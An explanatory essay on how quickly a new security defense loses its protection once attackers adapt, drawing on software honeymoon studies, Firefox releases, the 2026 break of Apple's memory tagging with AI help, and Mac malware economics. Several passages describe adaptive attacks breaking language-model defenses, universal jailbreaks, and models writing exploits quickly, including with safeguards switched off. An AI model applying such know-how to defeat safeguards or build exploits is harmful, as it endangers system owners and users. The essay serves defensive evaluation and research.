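# How quickly new defenses lose their advantage once attackers adapt

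## Why an untested defense can look strong

A computer defense stops people from making a system do what its owner does not want. Examples include a spam filter, a lock on a phone's software, and a rule that keeps a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon. Defenders usually judge a defense by running attacks against it and counting how many fail. But each attack was written to beat a particular system, and when the system changes, the attack may stop working for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the new defense. A defense's novelty advantage is the part of its measured protection that exists only because attackers have not yet worked on beating it. This advantage tends to shrink once they start.

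Suppose a shop runs its website on a popular server program, and a security tester has a collection of 200 attack programs that work against it. Each depends on some detail of the popular program, such as where it keeps its password file. The shop then moves to a little-known server program written by a small team. The tester runs all 200 attacks again, every one fails, and the shop's owner gets a report with a perfect score. But the small team made the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else, only in different places. A competent attacker who studied the new program for three weeks would find a way in, but nobody has yet had a reason to study it. The perfect score shows that an attacker with only the old collection can't get in, but not whether the program would withstand attacks written specifically for it.

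### Where the protection comes from

A score like that can have three sources, and they age very differently.

A defense may look strong because breaking it is intrinsically hard. Modern encryption relies on this kind of hardness, since finding a key by trial takes more computing than anyone can assemble, even for someone who knows how the cipher works. Many defenses that look hard to break are far easier than that. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of language-model defenses by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, sets the threshold for intrinsic hardness well above what a cluster of graphics processors can do in 24 hours. Breaking a defense with that much commodity hardware takes a lot of computing but is still feasible.

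A defense can also look strong because attacking it is possible but not worth the cost. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Cormac Herley considers a criminal who wants money. The criminal's average gain across all attempts, including failed ones, has to exceed the average cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into cash. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one success in every 20 tries. The criminal then needs some visible trait that is 500 times as common among good targets as among everybody else. Such traits are rare, so most of the people a criminal could rob are never targeted. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft technical report, gives the example of using a dog's name to get into a bank account. This may occasionally work, but learning the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

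*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) reports that attackers on the web go after roughly 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. The paper's explanation is that a new exploit (a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability) has a large up-front cost, while running an old one costs almost nothing, so attackers keep using the old exploit until owners have patched so many machines that it is no longer profitable. In attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software, the next attack on a machine after the first was more likely to reuse the old vulnerability than to try a new one until around 800 days had passed. The records date from 2013 or earlier, and the model covers only mass attackers. Well-funded groups that pick a few valuable targets behave differently.

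The remaining possibility is that nobody has tried, as with the shop's new server. Allodi and colleagues show that this can happen even if no one has judged the new target to be a bad one, because attackers don't spend money learning about new targets while the old ones are still profitable. Strictly speaking, only this kind of protection is novelty advantage, but in practice it is hard to separate from the protection that cost provides, because much of the cost of an attack is the work of inventing it. Once one curious person has done that work and published the result, the attack costs everyone else almost nothing and becomes profitable even if it never was before.

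From the outside, hardness, poor returns and plain inattention all produce the same row of failed attacks.

### Static and adaptive attacks

The tester's 200 programs are static attacks. A static attack is one that was finished before the defense existed or is reused against it without change. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned for the particular defense it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that the attacker starts work after the defenders have completely specified the defense, and gets to start again if they then modify it.

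A new defense can look strong against static attacks because researchers developed those attacks, down to their default settings, against earlier defenses. There is a good chance that they will work badly or fail against a new one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defenses, gives gradient masking as the typical example. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which indicates how to alter a picture slightly to change the classifier's answer the most. Some defenses scramble the gradient, so these attacks fail, but pictures that fool the classifier still exist and can be found by other methods. The guide calls resistance to static attacks "an absolute bare-minimum".

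A recent example comes from membership inference, in which an outsider tries to tell whether particular data went into training. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) scores attackers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing certain telltale tokens, the fragments into which a language model splits text, cut a naive attacker's score to 0.548. An attacker who knew about the removal got back up to 0.694 by using a different statistic, because the defense had left other evidence of membership in place.

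How far an attacker may adapt depends on the threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Nasr and colleagues use three levels of access to a language model: full knowledge of its internals, the ability to send inputs and see its numerical scores, and the ability to send inputs and see only the finished output. They set no tight limit on the attacker's resources because they wanted to learn whether each defense could be broken at all. Under these conditions they broke 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. The design suits their purpose, but it doesn't show how long each defense would have delayed an attacker with limited resources.

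Attack success rate, the usual measure, can also mislead, because it can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved, and the two can differ widely. If an attacker makes ten tries at each of 100 goals, and exactly one try succeeds for each goal, the success rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by goals. Reporting only the single best attack can understate the risk. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 pictures, with no overlap, an attacker with both succeeds on 80, but the reported figure would be 40. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends taking the best attack for each picture separately.

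### Two half-lives

In discussions of how fast a defense's novelty advantage might shrink, "half-life" can mean two different quantities, and a figure for one can't be used for the other.

The decay half-life describes a single defense. It is the time after which that defense has lost half of its extra protection over the older deployment configuration, meaning the earlier way of building and running the system: its platform, model design, filters, settings and surrounding software. Suppose the old configuration blocks 40% of attacks and the new one blocks 90%, a gain of 50 points. Six months later testers measure again, using the attacks now in circulation, and the new configuration blocks 65%. Half the gain has gone, so the decay half-life is six months. If the decline is exponential, so that the same fraction of the remaining gain disappears in every equal period, then after *t* months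 the new configuration blocks

40 + 50 × (1/2)^(*t*/6) percent of attacks,

which comes to 52.5% after twelve months and about 46% after eighteen.

Real defenses may well not follow this curve. One published tool could cut the block rate from 90% to 45% over a weekend. The baseline also moves. If attackers have meanwhile improved against the old configuration and it now blocks only 30%, the gain at six months is 35 points and the half-life has not yet been reached. Some of the gain may also be permanent, because the new configuration is harder to beat even after attackers adapt. If 30 of the 50 points are permanent and the old configuration stays at 40%, the new one never drops below 70%. Its novelty advantage is then 20 points, and it has no half-life because it never loses half its gain.

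The survival half-life describes a group. It is the time or effort after which attackers have broken half of a set of comparable defenses. Imagine 20 companies that each release a similar filter, and a rule that a filter counts as broken once attackers reach more than half of their goals. If ten filters have fallen after eight months, the survival half-life is eight months. That says very little about how much any one filter still blocks at that point, since some may be at full strength and others useless. Change the rule for "broken" and the half-life changes with it. (A related quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time or effort that attackers break a defense still standing.)

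As early as 1993, in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues wanted to measure security by the extent to which a system could be expected to stay free of breaches under stated conditions, including attack. They complained that the security levels then in use reflected, at best, how extensive the safeguards were.

### Calendar time and attacker effort

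A defense's survival can be measured in calendar time or in attacker effort. Attacker effort is the work people put into trying to break the defense, counted in skilled hours, queries or computing cost.

The same defense can last for very different lengths of time, depending on how much effort attackers put in. If a defense takes 400 skilled hours to break and attackers put in a total of ten hours a month while the product is obscure, it lasts 40 months. If the product becomes popular and they put in 400 hours a month, it lasts one month. A half-life in months therefore depends on both the defense and how many people want to break it, so it can't be carried over to a product with a different audience.

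Some testers of language models now report directly how much effort an attack takes. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse, and these testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* measures the effort in working time. Between model generations, the time needed by the institute's red-teamers, people with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses, rose from minutes to several hours. The research organization FAR.AI reports the effort in dollars in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

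The owners of most defenses can point only to a period with no known break-ins, which is weak evidence that a defense is strong. Suppose an owner thinks a defense is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that there is a one in ten chance that a capable attacker will try it this year. A strong defense will certainly survive the year, but even a weak one that any serious attempt would break has a 90% chance of surviving. After a quiet year, the owner's confidence that the defense is strong should therefore rise from 50% to only about 53%. If the owner instead hired a red team that breaks weak defenses nine times in ten, and it failed to break this one, that confidence should rise to about 91%. The 53% figure also assumes that the owner would notice a break-in, and a careful attacker has every reason to hide it.

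Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can never show a system to be secure, only insecure, so a defense that has gone unbroken for years may still be weak. He mentions having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. The argument also applies to pessimists, because no evidence can refute an undated prediction that a defense will fall. Adding a time period makes the prediction testable, which is a good reason to talk about half-lives.

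### Kerckhoffs's principle and the argument over obscurity

Security engineers have a long-standing rule against relying on what attackers do not know. It goes back to *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article in which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. Gantmann and Akhawe reprint them in English in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. The second is that the system should not demand secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. Under the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key. Kerckhoffs reasoned that correspondents can change a key, but the tables, codebooks and machines pass through many hands, and an army could lose them in any engagement.

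Officers of the time argued that orders in the field matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes the enemy that long to read is good enough. Kerckhoffs thought this plausible at first sight but wrong. Some messages stay important for much longer, such as one from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And once the enemy has worked out one message, they can immediately read every other message in the same key. Changing the key often would help, but he did not trust anyone to manage it during a long campaign. His point about the key applies to defenses in general, since the first break may take a great deal of effort but later ones take very little.

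The modern case for the principle is mostly that secrets make a system fragile, since each secret it depends on is one more that can leak. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, therefore advises designers to have as few secrets as possible. He also concedes that the rule fits cryptography better than most things. A cipher's designer can put all the necessary secrecy into a key, but an airline has dozens of secrets, from the design of the cockpit door to the settings of the bomb detectors, and no way to reduce them to one.

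The strongest reply is *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay published by CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University. Its author helped to spread the slogan "no security through obscurity" and later thought people had taken it too far. The essay starts from the premise that a defense exists to raise the attacker's workload and improve the odds of catching the attacker in the act. Obscurity does both, because an attacker who does not know the system has to probe it, and probing is visible. Most systems in use contain undiscovered flaws, and their users are safer because those flaws remain unknown. But the essay warns that secrecy about a flaw will not hold indefinitely against determined opponents, so nobody should use it as the main protection.

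How long attackers take to adapt depends a good deal on how easily they can test the defense. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tried to reconcile cryptographers' preference for openness with the military's preference for secrecy. According to *Security by Obscurity*, a post on CITP's technology-policy blog at Princeton, his answer was that secrecy does little when attackers can easily test a system, and makes more sense when testing is difficult or impossible. A public chatbot is among the easier systems to test, since anyone can send it another message.

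Secrecy and unfamiliarity are separate, though the argument often treats them as the same. A fully public design can still have a large novelty advantage because nobody has studied it. Publishing the design saves attackers the work of discovering how the defense operates, but they still have to work out how to beat it. A tester who follows Kerckhoffs's principle and discloses the design therefore still needs someone to spend time trying to break it.

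In a comment on the CERIAS essay, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave what may be the best reason to still prefer secret keys over secret algorithms. We can calculate the odds of guessing a random key, but not the odds that an adversary will guess which algorithm is in use. Likewise, a defense's unfamiliarity may delay attackers, even for a long time, but nobody can tell from the design how long. The only way to measure the delay is to watch people attack it.

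## How long new software and hardware go before the first exploit

Software offers the longest record of attacks on new systems, because vendors date their releases and public databases date reported flaws. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) used those dates to measure how long a new release goes before anyone publishes a flaw that attackers could use. Users run into the most easily triggered ordinary bugs soon after a release, and reports tail off as developers fix them. If security flaws followed the same pattern, people would find them fastest in a program's first weeks, and the wait for the first one would be short.

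### The honeymoon effect

Clark and colleagues collected 700 versions of 38 popular software packages, including Windows, Mac OS X, Firefox and the Apache web server. They matched these to a set of more than 30,000 flaws that became public between January 1999 and January 2008, and selected flaws with a demonstrated practical exploit. They dated each flaw to the day a recognized source first published it.

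The honeymoon period is the time from a version's release to its first public flaw. The honeymoon ratio is that period divided by the time from the first flaw to the second. If a version's first flaw becomes public 90 days after release and its second 45 days later, the ratio is 2. Any ratio above 1 counts as a positive honeymoon. Because both times come from the same version, differences in popularity and quality between programs largely cancel out.

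Of the 700 versions, 431 (62%) had a positive honeymoon. Individual honeymoons ranged from a single day to more than three years.

| Versions | Median days from release to first flaw | Median honeymoon ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 110 | 1.54 |
| Major releases only | not given | 1.8 |
| Open source | 115 | 1.23 |
| Closed source | 98 | 1.48 |
| All, counting flaws already public at release | 83 | 1.0 |

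The overall median ratio of 1.54 is higher than the medians for both open-source and closed-source programs, although the median for a whole group should fall between those of its parts. The paper leaves 21 of the 700 versions out of both categories, which is hardly enough to explain the gap. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

In 77% of cases, the first flaw that people found in a new version also affected at least one earlier version. Clark and colleagues argue that these flaws can't have been easy to find, or someone would have found them before the new version came out. They conclude that, early in a version's life, attackers' familiarity with the program matters more than the quality of its code.

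A product's age can distort comparisons of its security, as two versions of Windows show. Microsoft credited a new development process with reducing flaws because people found 66 in Windows Vista during its first year, compared with 119 in Windows XP over the same period. But XP had been out for six years by then, and people had found only 28 flaws in it during its own first year.

### What a constant rate of discovery would give

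We would expect 50% rather than 62% if people found flaws in a version at a constant average rate, with no learning and no shortage of flaws. The wait for the first flaw and the wait from the first to the second would then have the same distribution, so the first wait would be longer half the time and the median ratio would be 1. This holds at any rate of discovery, so mixing buggy programs with solid ones doesn't change it.

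If each fix leaves fewer flaws to find, the wait for the first flaw should tend to be shorter than the wait for the second. With ten equally findable flaws, fixing one cuts the discovery rate by a tenth, so the first wait is longer only 9 times in 19, or 47%. If some flaws are easier to find than others, the figure drops further, because the easy ones are usually found first. The observed figure is 62%, above the 50% expected from a constant discovery rate, so discovery seems to have sped up.

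The size of the speed-up follows from the same model. Let the discovery rate be *a* before the first flaw and *b* after it. Then

median ratio = *b*/*a*, and the chance of a positive honeymoon = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

A median ratio of 1.54 implies positive honeymoons in 61% of versions, almost exactly what Clark and colleagues counted. Both figures therefore reflect the same finding, that people found flaws about one and a half times as fast after the first one as before it. This is a real advantage for new software, but a smaller one than the word "honeymoon" suggests.

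Chance is unlikely to explain this result if the versions are independent. A constant rate would give about 350 positive honeymoons out of 700, with a standard deviation of 13, and the observed 431 (62%) is six standard deviations above that. But versions of the same program share code, so one old flaw can be the first flaw of several versions. In the extreme case, where all versions of a package behave alike, there are only 38 independent observations, and 62% is 1.5 standard deviations above half. The true figure is somewhere between 1.5 and six standard deviations.

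The bottom row of the table includes versions released with flaws that were already public. On the day Microsoft released Windows 7, for example, people discovered that several viruses for Windows XP also worked on it. By the paper's count, 21% of first flaws were of this kind, and including them lowers the median ratio to 1.0. That doesn't rule out a honeymoon effect, because adding waits of zero days pulls down any median. Under a constant rate, making 21% of the first waits zero would give a median ratio of about 0.58, which is well below 1.0. For the person installing the software, though, the 83 days matter more than the 110, since an attacker can use an old flaw as well as a new one.

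### Other explanations for the honeymoon

The second flaw could also follow quickly on the first because vendors often publish several flaws together. When the first public flaw comes out on the same day as another, the wait for the second is zero, so the version automatically has a positive honeymoon. If that happened for 24% of versions and the others split evenly, 62% would have positive honeymoons even if attackers learned nothing. Clark and colleagues don't report how many flaws shared a date, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect this explains.

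A vendor may also fix its backlog of known flaws just before a release, which would lengthen the time before the first exploit. And a new version has few users at first, so attackers may ignore it because it offers little reward. That delay would end when customers upgraded, whether or not anyone had studied the program.

Short-lived versions can also distort the measured honeymoon. The study included 508 open source versions, and those projects released new versions much faster than commercial vendors did. When a version lasts only a few weeks, researchers soon move on to its successor, and a database may later list the old version as affected by a flaw they found in the new one. The old version's measured honeymoon then depends partly on when researchers examined the new version. This can't fully explain the results, because the ratio is higher for major releases, which should be less affected.

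The evidence from old code is mixed. If unfamiliarity causes honeymoons, they should be weaker when the first flaw is in code that attackers have had years to study. As expected, the median ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was new to the version, but the share of positive honeymoons was still 62% when the first flaw was old. Either attackers have to relearn something with every release, or part of the effect comes from something else, such as how vendors publish flaws.

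Clark and colleagues suggest three causes. The second flaw may resemble the first, the tools that found the first may make the second easier to find, or news of a flaw may attract more attackers. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Firefox's rapid releases

Four years later, *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014), by three of the same researchers and a new colleague, made a cleaner comparison between two kinds of Firefox release. In June 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version of the browser every six weeks. It also maintained an extended-support version for organizations, which started from the same code but received little except security fixes for about a year. Each rapid version added an average of 290,000 lines of code, against 4,700 for each update to the extended version.

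Over the same period, 465 flaws became public in the rapid versions and 420 in the extended ones, and all 420 also affected the rapid versions. The difference should have been much larger if new code were easy to attack. On average, 3% of the flaws affecting a rapid version were in its new code and were found while that version was current.

The 97% figure partly reflects how much of the browser was old code, since each release changed only about 10% of it. If people had found flaws evenly across the program, the new code would have supplied at most around 10% of them. It supplied about 3%, which is perhaps a threefold advantage. That advantage was also short, since 41.5% of the flaws that originated in rapid-release code became public while the version that introduced them was still current, which usually meant within six weeks.

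The advantage may not come from attackers' unfamiliarity with new code. New Firefox code spent 18 weeks in public development and testing before release, so testers could remove flaws and attackers could study the code before the count began. Squarefree's blog post *Rapid releases and security* adds that security reviews happened earlier and more consistently under Mozilla's new release schedule. Better reviews would leave fewer flaws in new code regardless of what attackers knew.

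In the Firefox data, flaws also became public unevenly, with 76 in one six-week period in early 2013 and one in the next. Discovery can hardly have been that irregular. Both studies can only date a flaw from its disclosure, so the honeymoon looks longer than it was if an attacker found the flaw earlier and kept quiet.

Constant change made little difference to users overall. The new code had some temporary protection, but people kept finding flaws in the old code, and the rapid versions had slightly more known flaws in the end than the extended ones.

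### Memory tagging on Apple's chips

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is designed to keep attackers from exploiting memory-corruption flaws, which let them read or change memory that a program should not be touching. In a buffer overflow, for example, data runs past the end of one block of memory into the next. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using a block after releasing it, when the system may already have reused it for something else.

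Memory tagging gives each block of memory a secret tag, and the processor allows access only if the request carries the same tag. Neighboring blocks have different tags, so the processor blocks an overflow from one block into the next. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, so the processor blocks requests that carry the old tag. In both cases, the operating system can then shut the program down.

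The chip designer Arm published a memory tagging specification in 2019 to help developers find bugs. Apple's September 2025 launch announcement, *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, says the specification was not enough to stop attackers, partly because one of its modes reported errors only after a delay, which gave them time to act. Researchers had also shown that they could work out the tags on Google's Pixel phones from the processor's behavior. Apple's system checks every tagged access immediately, separates different types of data in memory, and hides the tags from this kind of attack.

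From 2020 to 2025, Apple's own attack team tried to break the design, first on paper and later on prototype hardware. The team adapted older exploit chains, which are series of flaws that an attacker combines to take over a device. Because Apple expected real attackers to adapt too, the team also tried newer flaws that seemed most likely to work against the design. The team could not get any of the chains working again. Apple acknowledged that a few flaws still work, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block, where the tag never changes.

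Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) reported the first public break of MIE on May 14, 2026. Calif, a small security firm, had taken over a Mac with Apple's M5 chip while MIE was protecting the kernel, the core of the operating system. Its staff worked with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted access to partly because it could combine flaws into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Bruce Dang of Calif found the flaws on April 25, two colleagues joined him, and the exploit worked by May 1.

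To use the exploit, an attacker must already be able to run a program on the Mac as an ordinary user. The exploit then combines two separate flaws to give that user full control. According to Calif's July follow-up, *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, one flaw leaks leftover kernel memory and the other makes the kernel treat one kind of object as another, and both depend on the Mac connecting to a malicious file server. Calif says Mythos Preview found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past MIE took human expertise.

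With MIE, the processor still blocks ordinary overflows into neighboring memory blocks and the reuse of old ones, and Calif still describes the system as blocking many classes of flaws. Apple built it mainly against spyware companies that break into iPhones, often at a cost of millions of dollars. Calif's exploit shows that MIE can't be relied on to contain every memory flaw in the kernel, but it doesn't show that such a company could now break into an iPhone 17, because it runs on a Mac and can't be used to break in from outside.

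### Eight months or one week

The first public exploit appeared about eight months after the September launch, but it took the attackers less than a week of work.

The eight-month figure depends on when someone with the right skills decided to try and what tools they had. It also depends on the starting date. MIE was available only on new iPhones at launch, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) noted that Apple had not said whether Macs would get it. The Macs that Calif attacked got MIE later, so for them the interval was shorter than eight months. The figure also counts only announced exploits, and a spyware company that had an earlier one would have kept it secret.

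The week starts when Dang found the flaws, so it leaves out any time spent looking for them. It also leaves out what the team had learned beforehand. Calif had been reporting flaws to Apple since March and studying how to beat memory tagging with AI. If the three people named had each worked ten hours a day for all seven days, they would have spent 210 hours in total. Others may have spent much longer and failed, but people seldom publish failures.

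In July, Calif published details of the two flaws and challenged others to build their own exploit from them. Suiche (2026), in *Calif MIE, Part I*, tried this with an AI agent running Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. After 43 hours of active work over five days, the agent could change some kernel memory but did not have full control. It had failed to finish in about the time Calif's team needed, even though it was given the flaws. The comparison is imperfect because the agent attacked a virtual machine, where one of the flaws leaked much less useful information than it would on a busy real Mac.

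Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6, which was available by July 27. In *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6*, Apple credits the object-confusion flaw to Calif and several other finders, so the flaw was not especially hard to find. (In macOS 26.5, Apple had fixed another flaw that Calif found, but the security blog ironPeak points out that this exploit didn't use it.) The fixes block this exploit, but it is harder to judge from outside whether the same technique would work with other flaws. Calif promised a full technical report after a conference talk on August 5, but its list of Apple research, which runs to September 30, doesn't include one.

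### How fast flaws now become exploits

Calif started with flaws that Apple didn't know about. Attackers can skip that search by waiting for a vendor to publish a fix, comparing the software before and after, and attacking anyone who hasn't updated. Security researchers call such a published flaw an N-day. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how much language models speed up this process.

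Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took hours to develop exploits that had taken experts weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reports that the model developed exploits for 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws, the first in 31 minutes, for less than $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. SecurityWeek reports a lower total of 16 working exploits for Firefox and Windows combined. Anthropic's public models also produced some exploits when the researchers switched off the models' safeguards.

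Microsoft's ratings are forecasts of what attackers will bother to exploit, so they become less reliable as exploits get cheaper. An attacker who would not spend three weeks of an expert's time on a flaw may well spend $2,000 on it. The expense of writing exploits gave older software some of its protection, so the 110-day median from 1999 to 2008 is a poor guide to how long a new release would last today.

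Calif's work on another Mac flaw shows the same speed outside Anthropic's tests. On August 6, Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6.1* (2026) announced a fix for a flaw that let attackers on the network log in to Screen Sharing without valid credentials. The flaw was a mistake in checking a login, which memory tagging does not protect against. By August 10, Calif had worked out from the fix how to exploit the flaw, according to Mr. Macintosh's *macOS Tahoe 26.6.1 UPDATE NOW!* (2026).

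Records of real break-ins also show fast exploitation, though they provide less evidence about AI. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the security firm's 2025 investigations, found that exploits were the most common way in, at 32% of cases. Mandiant estimated the average time to exploit at minus seven days, as quoted in Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), meaning that attackers on average struck a week before a fix existed. That average covers only flaws that attackers used, and they ignore most flaws, so it doesn't show how long a typical flaw goes unexploited. Rapid7 (2026), another security firm, counted 146 newly published serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

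Mandiant still blamed most breaches in 2025 on human and organizational failures, and did not regard it as the year in which AI directly caused them. Those breaches all predate Anthropic's Mythos results. Even now, criminals with a working exploit have to find vulnerable targets.

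## Why criminals left Macintosh computers alone, and when they stopped

Apple's Macintosh computers had very little malicious software through most of the 2000s. In late 2010, the security company Sophos saw one or two attacks a week on Macs, compared with tens of thousands a day on Windows PCs, according to Fortune's *Is Mac under a virus attack* (2011). A new software release stays largely free of attacks for a few months at best, but the Mac did so for about a decade, even though anyone could buy one and study it.

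### Safer by design, or too few to rob

Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) sets out the two explanations people gave for why criminals left Macs alone. One was the design of the Mac's operating system, which descends from Unix. Engineers built Unix for many people sharing one machine, so an ordinary user can change their own files but not the core of the system. For many years, every Windows program ran with the same level of access. The other explanation was that criminals write malware for whatever system has the most victims. Securelist, a site run by the antivirus company Kaspersky, called it "a moot point" whether other systems were more secure than Windows XP.

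The argument that Macs were safer by design had some merit when they were compared with Windows XP, but less once Microsoft started to take security seriously. Researchers also kept finding new Mac flaws when offered prizes, as at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2009, 2010 and 2011. In Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, the computer scientist Stefan Savage said Apple had consistently trailed Microsoft in adopting standard security mechanisms. Antti Tikkanen of the antivirus company F-Secure saw no big difference between the Mac and Windows 7.

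Low market share doesn't fully explain why criminals left Macs alone, either. WeLiveSecurity's *Mac musings* (2009) notes that Mac users faced significant threats in the 1990s, when Macs were also a minority. Low market share only deters attackers who want money, and it probably didn't protect Macs then because many early virus writers wanted amusement or notoriety, which they could get on a small platform.

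In 2011 the Apple blogger John Gruber published a post listing expert predictions of a wave of Mac malware, going back to 2004, that had not come true. Those predictions gave no dates, but Adam O'Donnell, then at the security company Cloudmark, had made one that was easier to check.

### O'Donnell's threshold

In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to work out how common Macs would have to be before criminals made more money from them than from Windows. He assumed that every Windows user runs antivirus software, that no Mac user does, and that every infected computer is worth the same.

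Let *f* be the share of computers that run Windows, so that 1 − *f* is the Mac share. Let *d* be the fraction of attacks that antivirus software stops, and *v* the value of a victim. An attack on Windows then earns (1 − *d*)*fv* and an attack on Macs earns (1 − *f*)*v*. The two are equal when

Solving (1 − *d*)*f* = 1 − *f* gives *f* = 1/(2 − *d*), so the threshold Mac share is (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*).

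O'Donnell put *d* at 80%, so the threshold was 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%. At that threshold, a group of 600 computers has 100 Macs and 500 Windows machines. Antivirus software protects 400 of the Windows machines, which leaves 100 open to attack, the same as the number of Macs.

| Attacks that Windows antivirus stops | Mac share at which criminals switch |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
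| 88% | 10.7% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 95% | 4.8% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

Better antivirus software on Windows therefore makes Macs less safe, even if nothing about the Mac changes.

O'Donnell presented the model at a 2008 workshop, and the summary in the magazine ;login: includes his full payoff table, in which users can also choose which platform to defend. While Macs are below the threshold, attacking Windows pays better whatever users do, so a Mac owner loses nothing by skipping antivirus software. Above the threshold, attacking Macs pays better only while their owners stay undefended. If Mac owners all installed antivirus software and Windows users dropped theirs, criminals would earn more by going back to Windows.

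### Flashback

In April 2012, a program called Flashback infected more than 650,000 Macs according to The Conversation's *Think your Macs beyond malware attack*, or around 700,000 according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). Scientific American reported that about 10 million people, or 17% of Mac users, had systems too old for Apple's fix. That implies a total of around 60 million Macs, so Flashback infected a little over 1% of them.

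Flashback used a flaw in Java, a system that lets the same program run on different kinds of computer. Oracle, which owns Java, had already released a fix, but Apple issued its own version of Java and was slow to update it. An April 2012 Forbes article by Andy Greenberg, carried by MacSurfer, put the delay at 48 days, while Scientific American put it at about three months. The flaw was public throughout the delay, and attackers could find it without knowing much about the Mac.

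Rik Farrow, the editor of ;login:, had hoped Unix-based systems would be harder to attack in this way. But Flashback didn't need to touch the protected core of the system. It installed itself in the user's own folders, which any program the user starts can write to, and set itself to run at every login. Unix still separated users from one another, but that didn't protect a user's data from a program running under that user's own account.

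Farrow put the Mac's share at about 11%, well short of 16.7%, so by O'Donnell's figures Mac owners should have had a few more years before criminals targeted them. If the threshold was 11%, antivirus software was stopping about 88% of attacks (1 − 0.11/0.89). The 11% figure fits the United States better than the world. Scientific American put the worldwide share at roughly 7%, and a threshold that low would mean antivirus software was stopping about 92% of attacks.

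O'Donnell told Greenberg that antivirus software had become better than he expected. In a March 2012 test by AV-Comparatives, the worst product detected 93.1% of samples and the best 99.7%. Greenberg put 93% into the formula and got a threshold of 6.5%, which he noted Apple had passed years earlier.

This makes the model fit a little too easily. With the best product's score, the threshold is 0.3%, which implies that criminals would have attacked Macs heavily from the start. The laboratory scores probably also overstate the protection, because O'Donnell's 80% referred to new malware, which criminals can adjust until antivirus programs miss it. The laboratories tested collected samples, which are closer to a static attack. WeLiveSecurity had complained in 2009 that the one-sixth threshold was an arbitrary figure presented as game theory. The complaint looks fair about the number itself, because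 the formula can match almost any date if we choose the detection rate afterwards.

### What the model leaves out

The assumption that Mac users had no antivirus software was close to the truth. ABC News' *Paradise Lost* said in 2009 that the vast majority had no protection, and even most of the security experts Farrow asked in 2012 did without it. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because if Macs had the same protection as PCs, *d* would cancel out and the threshold would be 50%. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) works through a case in which Windows has 85% of the market, while Macs have 4% and block 80% of attacks. In that case, criminals stick to Windows until it blocks 99% of attacks.

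The assumption that every PC had antivirus software was much less accurate. If only 70% did, and it stopped 80% of attacks, the overall detection rate would be 56%. The threshold would then rise to 31%, which would make Flashback harder to explain.

O'Donnell told Greenberg that he had also left out the cost of switching from Windows to Macs. Savage said a criminal who switched would give up Windows malware-writing tools, markets for buying and selling malware, and plenty of published information on attack techniques, and a community like that takes time to build. Tikkanen said there was no real market for Mac malware or for tools to write it, so attackers had to make their own. The protection Macs got from this lack of tools and markets was novelty advantage in the strict sense, and the rest came from the poor returns on attacking them.

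People had started on that work before Flashback. In May 2011 the Danish security firm CSIS found someone selling a kit for building Mac malware, the first of its kind, according to Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that the seller said it was partly interchangeable with Windows kits, so a buyer could keep using much of what they already had. O'Donnell said at the time that people were "testing the waters".

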